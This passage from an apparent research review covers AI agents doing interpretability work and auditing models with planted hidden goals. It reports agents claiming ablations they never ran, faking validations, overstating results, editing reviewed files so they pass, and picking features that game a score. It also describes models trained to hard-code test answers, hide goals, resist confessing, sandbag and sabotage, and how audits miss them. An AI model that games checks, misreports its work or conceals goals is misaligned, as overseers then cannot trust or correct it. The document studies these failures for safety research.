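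The agents also scored low on steering partly because they couldn't steer during the search. The tool gave them only activations and ranks, so they had to guess a feature's causal effect from when it fired. This can't explain the whole gap, because Tan and colleagues chose most of the expert features by activation too. Still, the three repeated runs suggest that a steering test during the search would help. Keeping only the best-steering feature from each agent's three attempts at a task would raise Grok 4.6's average from 31.5 to 46.0 and Sonnet 5's from 29.7 to 42.9. These gains are somewhat inflated, because the same scores are used to choose the features and to calculate the averages.

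Giving agents the steering score would also give them a reason to exploit it. The score measures how strongly the concept appears in an answer and doesn't penalise answers that are otherwise useless. On the real estate task, Kimi K3 chose a feature that scored 94.4, while the expert's feature scored 39.4, but the judge classed 52.5% of the outputs from Kimi's feature as broken. An agent that optimised for this score would tend to choose such features unless the score also penalised broken text.

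Stronger models will probably narrow the gap. The four agents that Tan and colleagues could match to a general index of model ability ranked in nearly the same order on the benchmark as on the index, though four is a very small sample.

### How far to trust the expert and the judge

That real estate result also shows that it is possible to score higher than the expert reference. The cat feature came from a public steering preset on Neuronpedia, a repository of model features. The experts picked most of the others by a short screening procedure that used the benchmark's own evaluation texts. The agents never saw those texts, so the expert's selectivity score of 98.9 may owe part of its lead to features being chosen and scored on the same texts, and the true gap may be smaller than six points.

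The expert's Portuguese feature doesn't cleanly represent the Portuguese language either. In Sol's tests, it fired at 33.7 on an English description of Portuguese, higher than on either of the Portuguese texts tested alongside it. When Claude Opus 4.8 tried a French passage about Brazil, the feature fired at 45.6. On the official texts, the feature separates Portuguese from the controls perfectly, but by a narrow margin. The weakest Portuguese sentence activated it at 14.4, and an English sentence about Portuguese grammar at 13.0. An agent would have had good reason to reject this feature after seeing the English and French results, but it would have lost points for doing so.

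GPT-4o's ratings also contain errors. When asked for a four-line poem, Gemma, steered with the feature Opus 4.8 had chosen, wrote eleven repetitive lines, and GPT-4o gave it full marks for following the instruction. The steering score doesn't include that rating, but it does include GPT-4o's rating of how strongly the concept appears, which can also be inconsistent. A Portuguese explanation of web requests, steered with Sol's feature, got 2.5 out of 4 for being in Portuguese, while a similar one steered with the expert's feature got 4. Averaging over 20 requests reduces such errors, but not any consistent bias in GPT-4o's ratings.

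The benchmark does avoid one problem, false reports from agents, by grading only the submitted feature. The speaker in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes agents that claimed to have run ablations (experiments that switch a component off) when their code showed they hadn't.

A more basic problem is that a good label score doesn't show that a model has learned the concept. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare the field to a study in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They point out that SAEs, probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test findings against explicit alternative hypotheses. For feature labels, one such test would be to run the whole pipeline on a random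 network and compare its label scores with the real model's.

### Labels for what a feature does

Some researchers now doubt that they need an SAE at all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes the working hypothesis that a network's own neurons are understandable enough for agents to study directly. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports supporting experiments from Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata also works. Agents ran experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, and wrote a description of each neuron. Given only the description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This was the easy version of the test, because passages that activate the neuron were compared with random text.

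They also ran a much stricter test than sorting texts. They switched a neuron off, had the judge predict its activity token by token from the description, and used the predicted values in its place. In the range where the neuron is most active, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage to the model. But the replacement still uses the neuron's real output direction, so the description only has to capture when and how strongly the neuron activates, and can leave out what the neuron contributes to the model's answer.

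*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example of such an omission. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the model more likely to say "John", whether the subject is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the Gospel writer John. The neuron's automatic description, which covers when it fires, doesn't mention John.

Another approach replaces the dictionary with free text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a piece of internal activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from the description. Descriptions are scored by how closely the rebuilt activity matches the original, which requires no judge. Because this score doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, the researchers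 had to confirm their main findings by other methods.

The most direct way to improve agents' steering is to show them what a component adds to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap had either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons, using both the texts that activate them and a readout of what they contribute to the model's answer. The chosen neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The models and tests differ from those in SAEScientist-Bench, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that part of the steering gap comes from the limited information agents had, and that better tools would shrink it.

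## Can AI agents find circuits and explain what they do?

A model uses several components together to complete a sentence with the right name, and labelling features one at a time doesn't explain how they do it. Ordinary algorithms that don't use a language model now do most of the searching for these components, which together are called a circuit. Agents are then used to explain what each component contributes, and these explanations are much harder to check.

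### Locating a circuit

The components in a circuit are usually attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's, and MLPs, which process the information at a single position. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers had been finding circuits by hand. Researchers chose a behaviour and a way to measure it, decided how finely to divide the model, and patched connections one at a time to see which mattered. For example, GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. To study this behaviour by patching, researchers need a second version of each sentence in which the start year ends in 01, so that almost any ending would be valid.

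Conmy and colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the model's output and works back towards the input. At each connection, it substitutes the signal from the second sentence and deletes the connection permanently if

D(full model, circuit without the connection) − D(full model, circuit) < *τ*.

Here D measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ (the KL divergence), and *τ* is a threshold that the researcher sets. On the year task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and people had already found all 68 by hand. It was less reliable elsewhere. On two toy models, it did poorly when it substituted signals from a second input but recovered the circuit perfectly when it substituted zeros.

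ACDC has to run the model again for every connection it tests, which becomes expensive in large models. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated the effects instead:

effect of patching ≈ (*e*′ − *e*) · ∂*L*/∂*e*.

In this formula, *e* is the connection's normal signal, *e*′ is the substitute, and ∂*L*/∂*e* is how quickly the measured behaviour *L* changes as the signal changes. Two forward runs and one backward run give an estimate for every connection at once. The estimates are rough, and on one task they explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects. Across three tasks, however, the method recovered published circuits better overall than ACDC did.

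One cause of error is that *L* may be flat around *e* but very different at *e*′. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) therefore averaged the slope over five points between the two inputs. This method, EAP-IG, became a standard baseline.

### Scoring a circuit

To find out whether an algorithm has located the right circuit, researchers usually replace every signal outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. Hanna and colleagues use the example of "The keys on the cabinet", which a model should continue with "are". They take the replacement signals from "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". If the circuit contains everything that matters, the model should still prefer "are". The *faithfulness* score puts this on a scale:

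faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(nothing)).

Here *m* is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, and "nothing" means that every signal has been replaced. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full model scores "are" 4 points above "is", the model with every signal replaced scores it 4 points below, and the circuit alone scores it 3.2 points above. The circuit's faithfulness is then (3.2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.9.

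A computer can calculate this score without human judgment, so researchers can compete at locating circuits. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public leaderboard with private test sets. One of its measures is how far a method's circuits fall from a faithfulness of 1, averaged over many circuit sizes. On a much-studied GPT-2 task, random circuits score 0.75 and EAP-IG scores 0.03. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest on the same benchmark in which three teams entered eight methods. The best entries reached 0.02 on the GPT-2 task, mostly by combining existing methods or discarding connections whose effects varied between samples. This work fits the claim about checkability because it has a fixed target, a hidden test and small improvements that add up.

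The score is less reliable than it looks on the leaderboard. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) showed that small, reasonable changes in how researchers replace signals from outside the circuit often change the score a lot. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for circuit research, such a change can reverse the ranking of discovery methods, so scores from different papers aren't comparable.

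In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the score ranks the better of two equal-sized circuits higher. They counted a circuit as better if it gave the full model's answer more often on new prompts. Among circuits from four discovery methods, the score ranked the worse one higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. For edited versions of the published year-comparison circuit, the error rate was 4.4% when the replacements were signals from other prompts and 53.4% when they were zeros.

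Geng and colleagues attribute this to replacing most of the model, which changes the inputs to the part that remains. A circuit can then score well because it tolerates unusual inputs, even if the intact model doesn't use it. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected errors, the preference reversed in 96. Their own measure also has limits. It counts matching answers, while the score compares whole probability distributions, so the two would sometimes disagree anyway. It also runs the circuit with the rest of the model replaced.

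Backup components cause a different error. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 answers "Mary". The main heads copy that name to the end of the sentence, and backup heads take over if the main heads fail. Removing only the main heads therefore seems to have little effect. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measured an effect of 0.14 for the main heads and 0.74 for the backups, wrongly ranking the backups as more important. When later components were held fixed so that none could compensate, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The paper also recommends measuring how much removing a circuit harms performance on its own task and on other tasks, because faithfulness measures neither.

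### Explaining circuits that come with an answer

Locating a circuit gives a list of parts, which some systems then describe with a fixed procedure. *ADAG* (2026), for example, presents a pipeline that traces a circuit, groups its features by their effects and has a language model describe each group. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used automatic labels to look for interesting circuits, and found river features active in a text that had not mentioned water. The model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead. Those labels are based on the texts that activate each feature, whereas a human researcher would also consider the prompt and the neighbouring features, and would run new experiments to settle doubts.

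Agents can also run new experiments. To grade them, researchers need circuits whose workings they already know. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark built from an existing collection of artificial models. To make each model, a compiler turns a short program into a neural network, and further training makes the weights resemble those of an ordinary model while each component keeps its function. The benchmark has 84 circuits with 163 annotated components. One circuit calculates the fraction of letters so far that are "x", so the input c, x, a gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. Its MLP detects each "x", and an attention head averages the detections.

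The agent gets the circuit and some example inputs and outputs. It has to give each component one of five role tags, describe in a sentence what the component does, and say what task the whole circuit performs. Khan and colleagues' agent, HYVE, goes through a loop for each component:

1. It plans and runs code to observe the component's activity.
2. It proposes a hypothesis.
3. It designs an intervention that should confirm or refute the hypothesis, and runs it. If the hypothesis fails, the agent tries another, up to three in total.

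In the "x" circuit, HYVE found that the MLP's output differed between "x" and other letters, and guessed that the MLP was an "x" detector. It then planned to swap the MLP's outputs for "x" and other letters. If the guess was right, the circuit should then count an "x" as another letter and another letter as an "x". This is a good test because the result would be different under most rival explanations.

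| Score (%) | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role tags | 74 | 79 | 76 | 67 |
| Descriptions | 46 | 58 | 59 | 25 |
| Whole task | 63 | 75 | 83 | 25 |
| Code that ran without errors | 52 | 93 | 80 | 62 |

The descriptions are the closest thing to a real explanation, and agents score much lower on them than on the tags. Two AI judges marked each description wrong, partly right or right, and the lower mark counted. The tags are easier to get right than they look, because 72 of the 163 components are "mappers" and an agent that always answered "mapper" would score 44%.

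The task score is a weak measure of whether an agent understands a circuit, because the agent can often guess the task from the example inputs and outputs. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with no prescribed loop. It matched HYVE's task accuracy of about 77%, but it intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In four cases it never loaded the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a broader survey, notes that interpretability agents can work from a model's behaviour alone, and that current tools for looking inside models haven't clearly helped them.

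### Where the loop breaks down

The agents' hypotheses were mostly sensible, but their plans for testing them were worse. On a sample of 17 components, human raters gave the three stronger models an average of 1.94 out of 2 for basing hypotheses on what they had observed. The test plans averaged 1.71 out of 2 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini and 1.24 for Claude. For example, one agent proposed that an MLP in a spam detector combined information from earlier words. It planned to switch off one neuron and see whether performance dropped, which would show that the neuron mattered but not whether the MLP combined anything.

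GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed, so it left more hypotheses unresolved than Claude or Gemini did. Agents commonly got array shapes wrong or misused the software library. Better coding should fix much of this, and Khan and colleagues suggest simpler tools. A plan that doesn't test the hypothesis is a more serious fault, because the code can run perfectly and the results can still seem to confirm the hypothesis.

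Removing the validation step lowered task accuracy by 14 points for Gemini, 10 for Claude, 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen, and description scores by only 1 to 7 points. Agents can therefore get most of their score from plausible first guesses, which are often right for these small algorithmic circuits. A researcher studying an unfamiliar circuit would need the validation step to tell the right guesses from the wrong ones.

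Khan and colleagues then tried HYVE on a circuit that arose naturally in training, a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Meta's Llama-3-8B. It includes backup heads and components that seem to carry the answer, though intervening on them makes little difference. The researchers used their own interventions to work out the role of each component as a reference. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct. They judged six of GPT-5.4's correct, three partly correct and one wrong.

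Of the ten components, Gemini got one right and seven wrong, although it had the highest description score on the artificial circuits. It repeatedly mistook signals that correlated with the answer for causes of it. Such a small sample may exaggerate the difference between the models, but the result is a reason not to choose an agent for real models by its score on artificial ones.

### Published findings as an answer key

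For naturally trained models, the obvious way to check an agent's explanations is to compare them with what human experts have already published. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried this on six published circuits, the largest with 64 attention heads. Their agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, studied one component at a time. It could patch activations, see which words a head attended to, and translate a layer's internal activity into the words it made more likely. After each round of results, it wrote three to five hypotheses and chose new experiments. It made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then used the agent's findings to group components with the same function.

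GPT-5 judged each explanation by matching it to a published one. By this standard, the agent came fairly close to the experts. But a simpler system, which gave Claude the results of a fixed set of experiments and asked for an explanation in one attempt, did about as well. Letting the agent choose its own experiments brought no consistent gain.

Haklay and colleagues argue that comparing an agent's answers with published ones is a faulty test, for three reasons. One is that the published answers can be wrong or incomplete. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, earlier researchers had labelled one attention head a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word just before. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that noticed this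 would lose points for disagreeing with the published label.

The comparison also ignores how a system reached its answer. When the agent studied the "Mary and John" circuit, it wrote new sentences to find out whether a head worked only with verbs of giving, or what it did when both people acted. The one-attempt system couldn't run such tests, yet it got similar marks. Lenient marking may be part of the reason. Each circuit has only two to seven published descriptions to choose from, so a vague explanation can still match the right one.

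Finally, the model may be able to recall or guess the answer without experiments. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the "Mary and John" circuit, it listed specific heads and their functions from memory. During the experiments, it hadn't mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations were worded differently from the original paper on the circuit. GPT-5, the judge, could also recall the circuit. For another circuit, Claude showed no sign of having memorised the original paper but guessed a similar mechanism without running any experiments.

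To see how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues gradually replaced the experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply, which wouldn't have happened if Claude had relied on memory alone. The stable accuracy before that point is harder to interpret, since Claude could have been remembering the answer or finding the real pattern despite the shuffled results.

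Khan and colleagues left the "Mary and John" task out of their benchmark for this reason, and picked an addition circuit published after their models' reported training cutoff. Later models are likely to train on each newly published circuit, so tests based on published circuits become less reliable over time.

### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging them should hardly change what the model predicts. They treat a head as two parts, one that determines which words it attends to (KQ) and one that determines what information it passes on (OV). They swap each part separately between two heads and measure how far the model's predictions of the next word move:

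distance between two heads = ½ (change after swapping KQ + change after swapping OV).

Each change is a Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. A good grouping should put heads with small distances together and heads with large distances apart. The silhouette score summarises this on a scale from −1 to 1. For each head, it calculates (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, where *a* is the average distance to the rest of the head's group and *b* is the average distance to the nearest other group.

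On the "Mary and John" circuit in GPT-2, random groups scored −0.28, the agent's groups averaged 0.03 and the experts' groups scored 0.21. On the 64-head circuit, the agent's groups averaged −0.13 and the experts' groups scored 0.17. In four of the five circuits tested, groupings with better scores tended to match the experts' groupings more closely, but in the fifth there was almost no relation.

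The test measures whether a grouping is coherent, not whether the explanation attached to it is true, so an agent could group four heads correctly and still misdescribe all four. It also covers only attention heads, not MLPs. If two heads in different layers do the same job but encode information differently, swapping them would disrupt the model and make them look unrelated. The test doesn't prevent memorisation either, because an agent that recited the published groups would get the same score as the experts. Haklay and colleagues call it a proof of concept. For now, it may be most useful for choosing among repeated runs of the same agent, which varied a great deal.

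### Reviewing research that agents produce

In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan calls the field a "dream problem" for research agents because the experiments run on a computer and interventions can test the claims. He thinks the bottleneck is reviewing the agents' work. He describes one agent that wrote a "validation" that only checked whether a component was on the agent's own list.

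His group's answer is a second agent, MechEvalAgent, which reviews research by running it. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner et al., 2026) tested it on 30 interpretability projects. Agents produced 20 of them, ten replicating known work and ten pursuing open questions, and humans produced the other ten. MechEvalAgent uses a checklist of yes-or-no questions to check whether the code and results support the claims, whether a fresh run gives the same results, and whether the finding holds for new data or another model.

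More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had a coherence failure, such as a claim without adequate evidence. Many of these were ordinary software problems, which occurred in human work as well as agents' work. Others undermined the main result. One agent reported that its experiment "strongly supports" a circuit that kept −4.2% of the model's preference for the right answer, which means the circuit slightly favoured the wrong one. Another presented a circuit as important although removing it did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components.

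Human experts using the same checklist agreed with MechEvalAgent more than 80% of the time. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 failures the experts found and reported 51 others that the experts had not. If all 51 are real, it found 118 of 138 failures. Versions of MechEvalAgent that couldn't run the code agreed with the experts only about 45% of the time. This supports judging automated research by its code and data, since a written report can be convincing but wrong.

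The comparison slightly favors MechEvalAgent, because it reviewed each project three times and counted a failure if any run found one, whereas one expert reviewed each project once. The experts, who were three of the paper's authors, rated the agent's reviews above 4.7 out of 5, but no outside group checked the 51 extra failures. In early runs, the agent sometimes edited the files it was reviewing so that they would pass, despite instructions not to. It also missed 20 failures that people found, including a figure that the report presented as an average over several tasks but that came from a single translation task. Tan says that nobody yet knows how to evaluate an evaluator like this.

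A human review took 2.2 hours on average. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour to review an agent's project and about an hour to review a human's. That is still slow compared with testing a feature label, which takes seconds. The check is also narrow, because a project can have working code, honestly reported statistics and reproducible results and still give the wrong account of what a component does.

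### How checkable is a circuit explanation?

Researchers can check an agent's explanation of a circuit quickly and fairly reliably when they already know what the circuit does. A program can compare the agent's tags with the correct ones, and the AI judges agreed well with human raters on a sample of descriptions. But researchers have such answers only for models they designed, and the circuits in AgenticInterpBench average about two components each. Testing agents on these circuits helps researchers find where agents go wrong, such as in designing tests, but it can't establish that an agent's explanation of a circuit in a deployed model is correct.

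When there is no built-in answer, some parts of an explanation are easier to check than others. A computer can test whether a set of components reproduces a behaviour, if researchers agree on how to replace the rest of the model. It can also test a specific causal prediction, such as what will happen if someone swaps the "x" detector's output. But a complete explanation implies many such predictions, and somebody has to choose the ones that would fail if the explanation were wrong, which is what agents do worst. Researchers also have to decide how often a head must fit a label to deserve it, even when the fit is easy to measure, as with the previous-token head's 42%.

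Work on circuits only partly supports the claim about interpretability. Before agents were used, algorithms were already finding circuits, with an automatic score to measure the results, but explaining a circuit still requires a reviewer who can judge whether the experiments were the right ones. Agents could reduce that reviewer's work by stating, before each intervention, which result would refute their hypothesis. Khan and colleagues also want incomplete and failed experiments to stay visible, so that a person can see which parts of an explanation an agent tested and which it guessed.

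## Does a correct account of a model's internals answer a safety question?

A label or circuit explanation can be correct and still leave an auditor unable to tell whether a model is safe. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a model to cheat on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to the tests. An SAE found a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which was closely related to the cheating. The AI agents auditing the model had this label but asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

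To conclude that a model has no hidden goal, an auditor has to know that the components they understand are the ones that drive its behaviour in the situations that matter, and that no unexamined component produces such a goal. Testing a component's label on new texts doesn't establish either of these things.

Some scores don't show whether a reader would learn anything true. The score for natural language autoencoders measures only how well one network rebuilds a model's internal activity from another network's description of it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no such score can guarantee that a reader can tell true accounts of the model from false ones. If the describing network always wrote "refuse" for "agree", and the rebuilding network had learned to swap the words back, the score would be the same, but the description would mislead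 a reader.

Denamganaï also tested two real models. An AI judge read the explanations and tried to pick out the true account of a conversation from near-copies with one or two false details. The judge closed only 12% of the gap between its baseline and a perfect score for one model and about 25% for the other, compared with 92–100% when it read the conversation itself. Secret codes like the one above didn't cause the low scores. More training may not help, because Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that performance on all their auditing tests improved early in training, but that extended training could make some results worse.

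### Planting an answer for auditors to find

Researchers can test interpretability on a task closer to safety by hiding a problem in a model and seeing whether an auditor finds it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which grade answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three identified the goal.

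A human team can play this game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but researchers can restart an AI agent as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes an agent that played the same game and could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the goal in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to winning. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

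### Do internal tools beat talking to the model?

Testing on one model can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattering users, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into models using either 40,000 documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker method that only shows the model discreet answers or a stronger one that also penalises confessions. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

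The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end, it listed ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and the audit succeeded if an AI classifier given the answer judged any of them correct. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the audited model's internals. With this tool, a helper model wrote the beginnings of many texts, and the audited model continued them outside the chat format, where it may reveal things that it hides as an assistant.

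The five internal tools were SAE features, two kinds of steering, the logit lens (which translates a middle layer's activity into likely next words) and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity). Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the audited model:

| Planting method | Training against confession | Change from adding an internal tool (percentage points) |
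| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | Less than 1 |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | −3.8 |

These changes roughly cancel out, so on average the internal tools gave no advantage over chat. Steering the model towards honesty did much of the harm, cutting the success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often produced false confessions of misbehaviour, which the agent then followed up. The other four tools averaged roughly 3 points better than chat, still far below the best text-based tools.

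Internal tools did help with some behaviours. One model, trained on documents with the weaker concealment, was sceptical of laws regulating AI. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with SAE features and 14 with an activation oracle, but in 15 with each of two text-based tools.

Anthropic's 2025 agents may have gained more from internal tools partly because their target had learned its goal from documents and other training data. The AuditBench agent was also a fairly weak model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may learn more from the same evidence.

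Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, did slightly better by training models to describe themselves. They trained a small add-on across hundreds of models with known behaviours, then attached it to the AuditBench models. Agents with this tool succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool based on model internals that they tested. With the add-on, a replica of the model from Anthropic's original game reported 16 of its 52 behaviours but never stated the goal that connected them. An auditor would have had 16 true facts and still needed to infer the goal.

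### Rewarding methods for being useful

Audits like these can compare tools, but their reliance on an AI classifier makes them a risky target for an agent trying to invent better ones. The scoring scheme in *Prospects for alignment automation* avoids AI judges. As a formula, its reward for helping a second agent with held-out tasks is

*R* = average over tasks of *R*ₜ(*A*with − *A*without, *C*without − *C*with),

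where *A* is the second agent's accuracy with or without the method's stored findings, *C* is the computation it uses, and *R*ₜ converts the two gains on task *t* into a score.

In one of the essay's tasks, the agent has to predict how much each worked example in a prompt contributes to the model's accuracy on, say, coding problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model solves 40% of the problems with no examples, 60% with only example 1, 50% with only example 2 and 80% with both. Example 1 adds 20 points on its own and 30 when example 2 is already in the prompt, so its average contribution, called its Shapley value, is 25 points. Example 2 adds 10 points on its own and 20 after example 1, so its Shapley value is 15 points.

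Two examples require only four measurements, but ten would require 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Suppose that without the stored findings, the agent makes 500 measurements and correctly names the most useful example in 60% of prompts. With the findings, it makes 200 measurements and is correct in 75%. We would then credit the method with raising accuracy by 15 percentage points while using 300 fewer measurements.

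A method could also earn this credit without explaining much. The essay's author gives a 35% chance to methods that explain much of a network's performance using something like circuits and features, 25% to a collection of task-specific predictors that offer people no systematic insight, and 15% to behavioural methods that beat interpretability on every task. Even a good method might not answer the safety question. The author expects the findings to help detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, because some of the tasks involve getting a model to perform its best. But it is unclear why the findings would reveal a goal that a model pursues over a much longer period than any of the tasks.

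In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this proposal. They trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules that depended on one to four of ten listed attributes. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 more. When the models hadn't been trained to explain their decisions, the agent's accuracy was 75.0% without tools and 79.7% with the best internal tool, which estimates how much each attribute affects the decision. SAEs (74.9%) and circuit tracing (73.3%) didn't improve accuracy. In a separate analysis, SAE signals were no better than chance at identifying which attributes the rule used.

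Zhong and colleagues then had Claude Code try to improve the predicting agent. It tried 78 variants in about 25.5 hours, for about $600. The best variant beat the previous best tool by 2.0 points on the type of decision used for development and by 1.4 points on other types, but most of these gains were within the margin of error. Claude Code mainly combined existing signals and found no new kind. So an agent can work towards such a score with very little human help, but this one improved existing methods only slightly.

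### Planted and natural behaviours

A good score on planted behaviours is useful only if natural ones are about as easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) made "model organisms" (models with a planted behaviour) by training three harmless quirks into small models with seven methods. They adjusted the training so that the models showed each quirk about equally often. Activation oracles revealed the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. The ranking of training methods also changed with the quirk and the base model, so researchers can't simply correct for the method used.

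Planting a behaviour can also make it unrealistically hard to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the training used to plant behaviours had damaged the general abilities of many published test models, including Pando's. When they retrained 80 of the Pando models by a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Damage to the models may therefore partly explain the logit lens's poor results in Pando.

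In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied surprising behaviour that nobody had planted. An agent looked for it in ordinary responses and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses when the code called the function's parameters "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when it called them "a" and "b".

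Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. It did no better with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or SAEs than with the conversation alone, even after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool.

Karvonen and colleagues think planted quirks are easier because they often show up as a concept that isn't in the prompt, so an agent can look for whatever is out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt. The tools' outputs generally mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. The autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

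In this experiment, tools could only read internal activity, because changing it would come close to running the test itself. That excludes steering, which exposed misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 after ordinary tests had found none. The behaviours also had causes that anyone could find by editing the prompt. Internal tools would be more valuable where editing the prompt can't reveal the cause, such as when an unspoken suspicion of being tested may have driven a model's answer. But in those cases, researchers also can't measure how often the tools are right.

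Researchers can make planted tests more informative by varying how they plant each behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues recommend using several training methods and base models, matching how often the models show the behaviour, and including models that learned it by imitation. Wang and colleagues would also check that each model still converses and reasons normally. Nobody yet knows which of these models most resembles a future model with a hidden goal.

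### When an audit finds nothing

An audit can also find nothing because it missed the problem. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds a share *d* of hidden goals, the chance after a clean result is

0.1(1 − *d*) / (0.1(1 − *d*) + 0.9).

Across all tools, AuditBench agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. With these values of *d*, a clean result lowers the 10% probability to about 5% and 8%, respectively. Repeating the audit lowers the probability much further only if the repeats miss different things.

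AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every model has a planted behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses. Shenoy and colleagues measured them for sandbagging. With their add-on, two models that secretly sandbagged reported something like it in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for other misbehaving models. This is useful evidence, but too weak to establish whether a single model is sandbagging.

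In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An agent ran about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher used its reports and the most suspicious conversations to identify all five models correctly within two hours.

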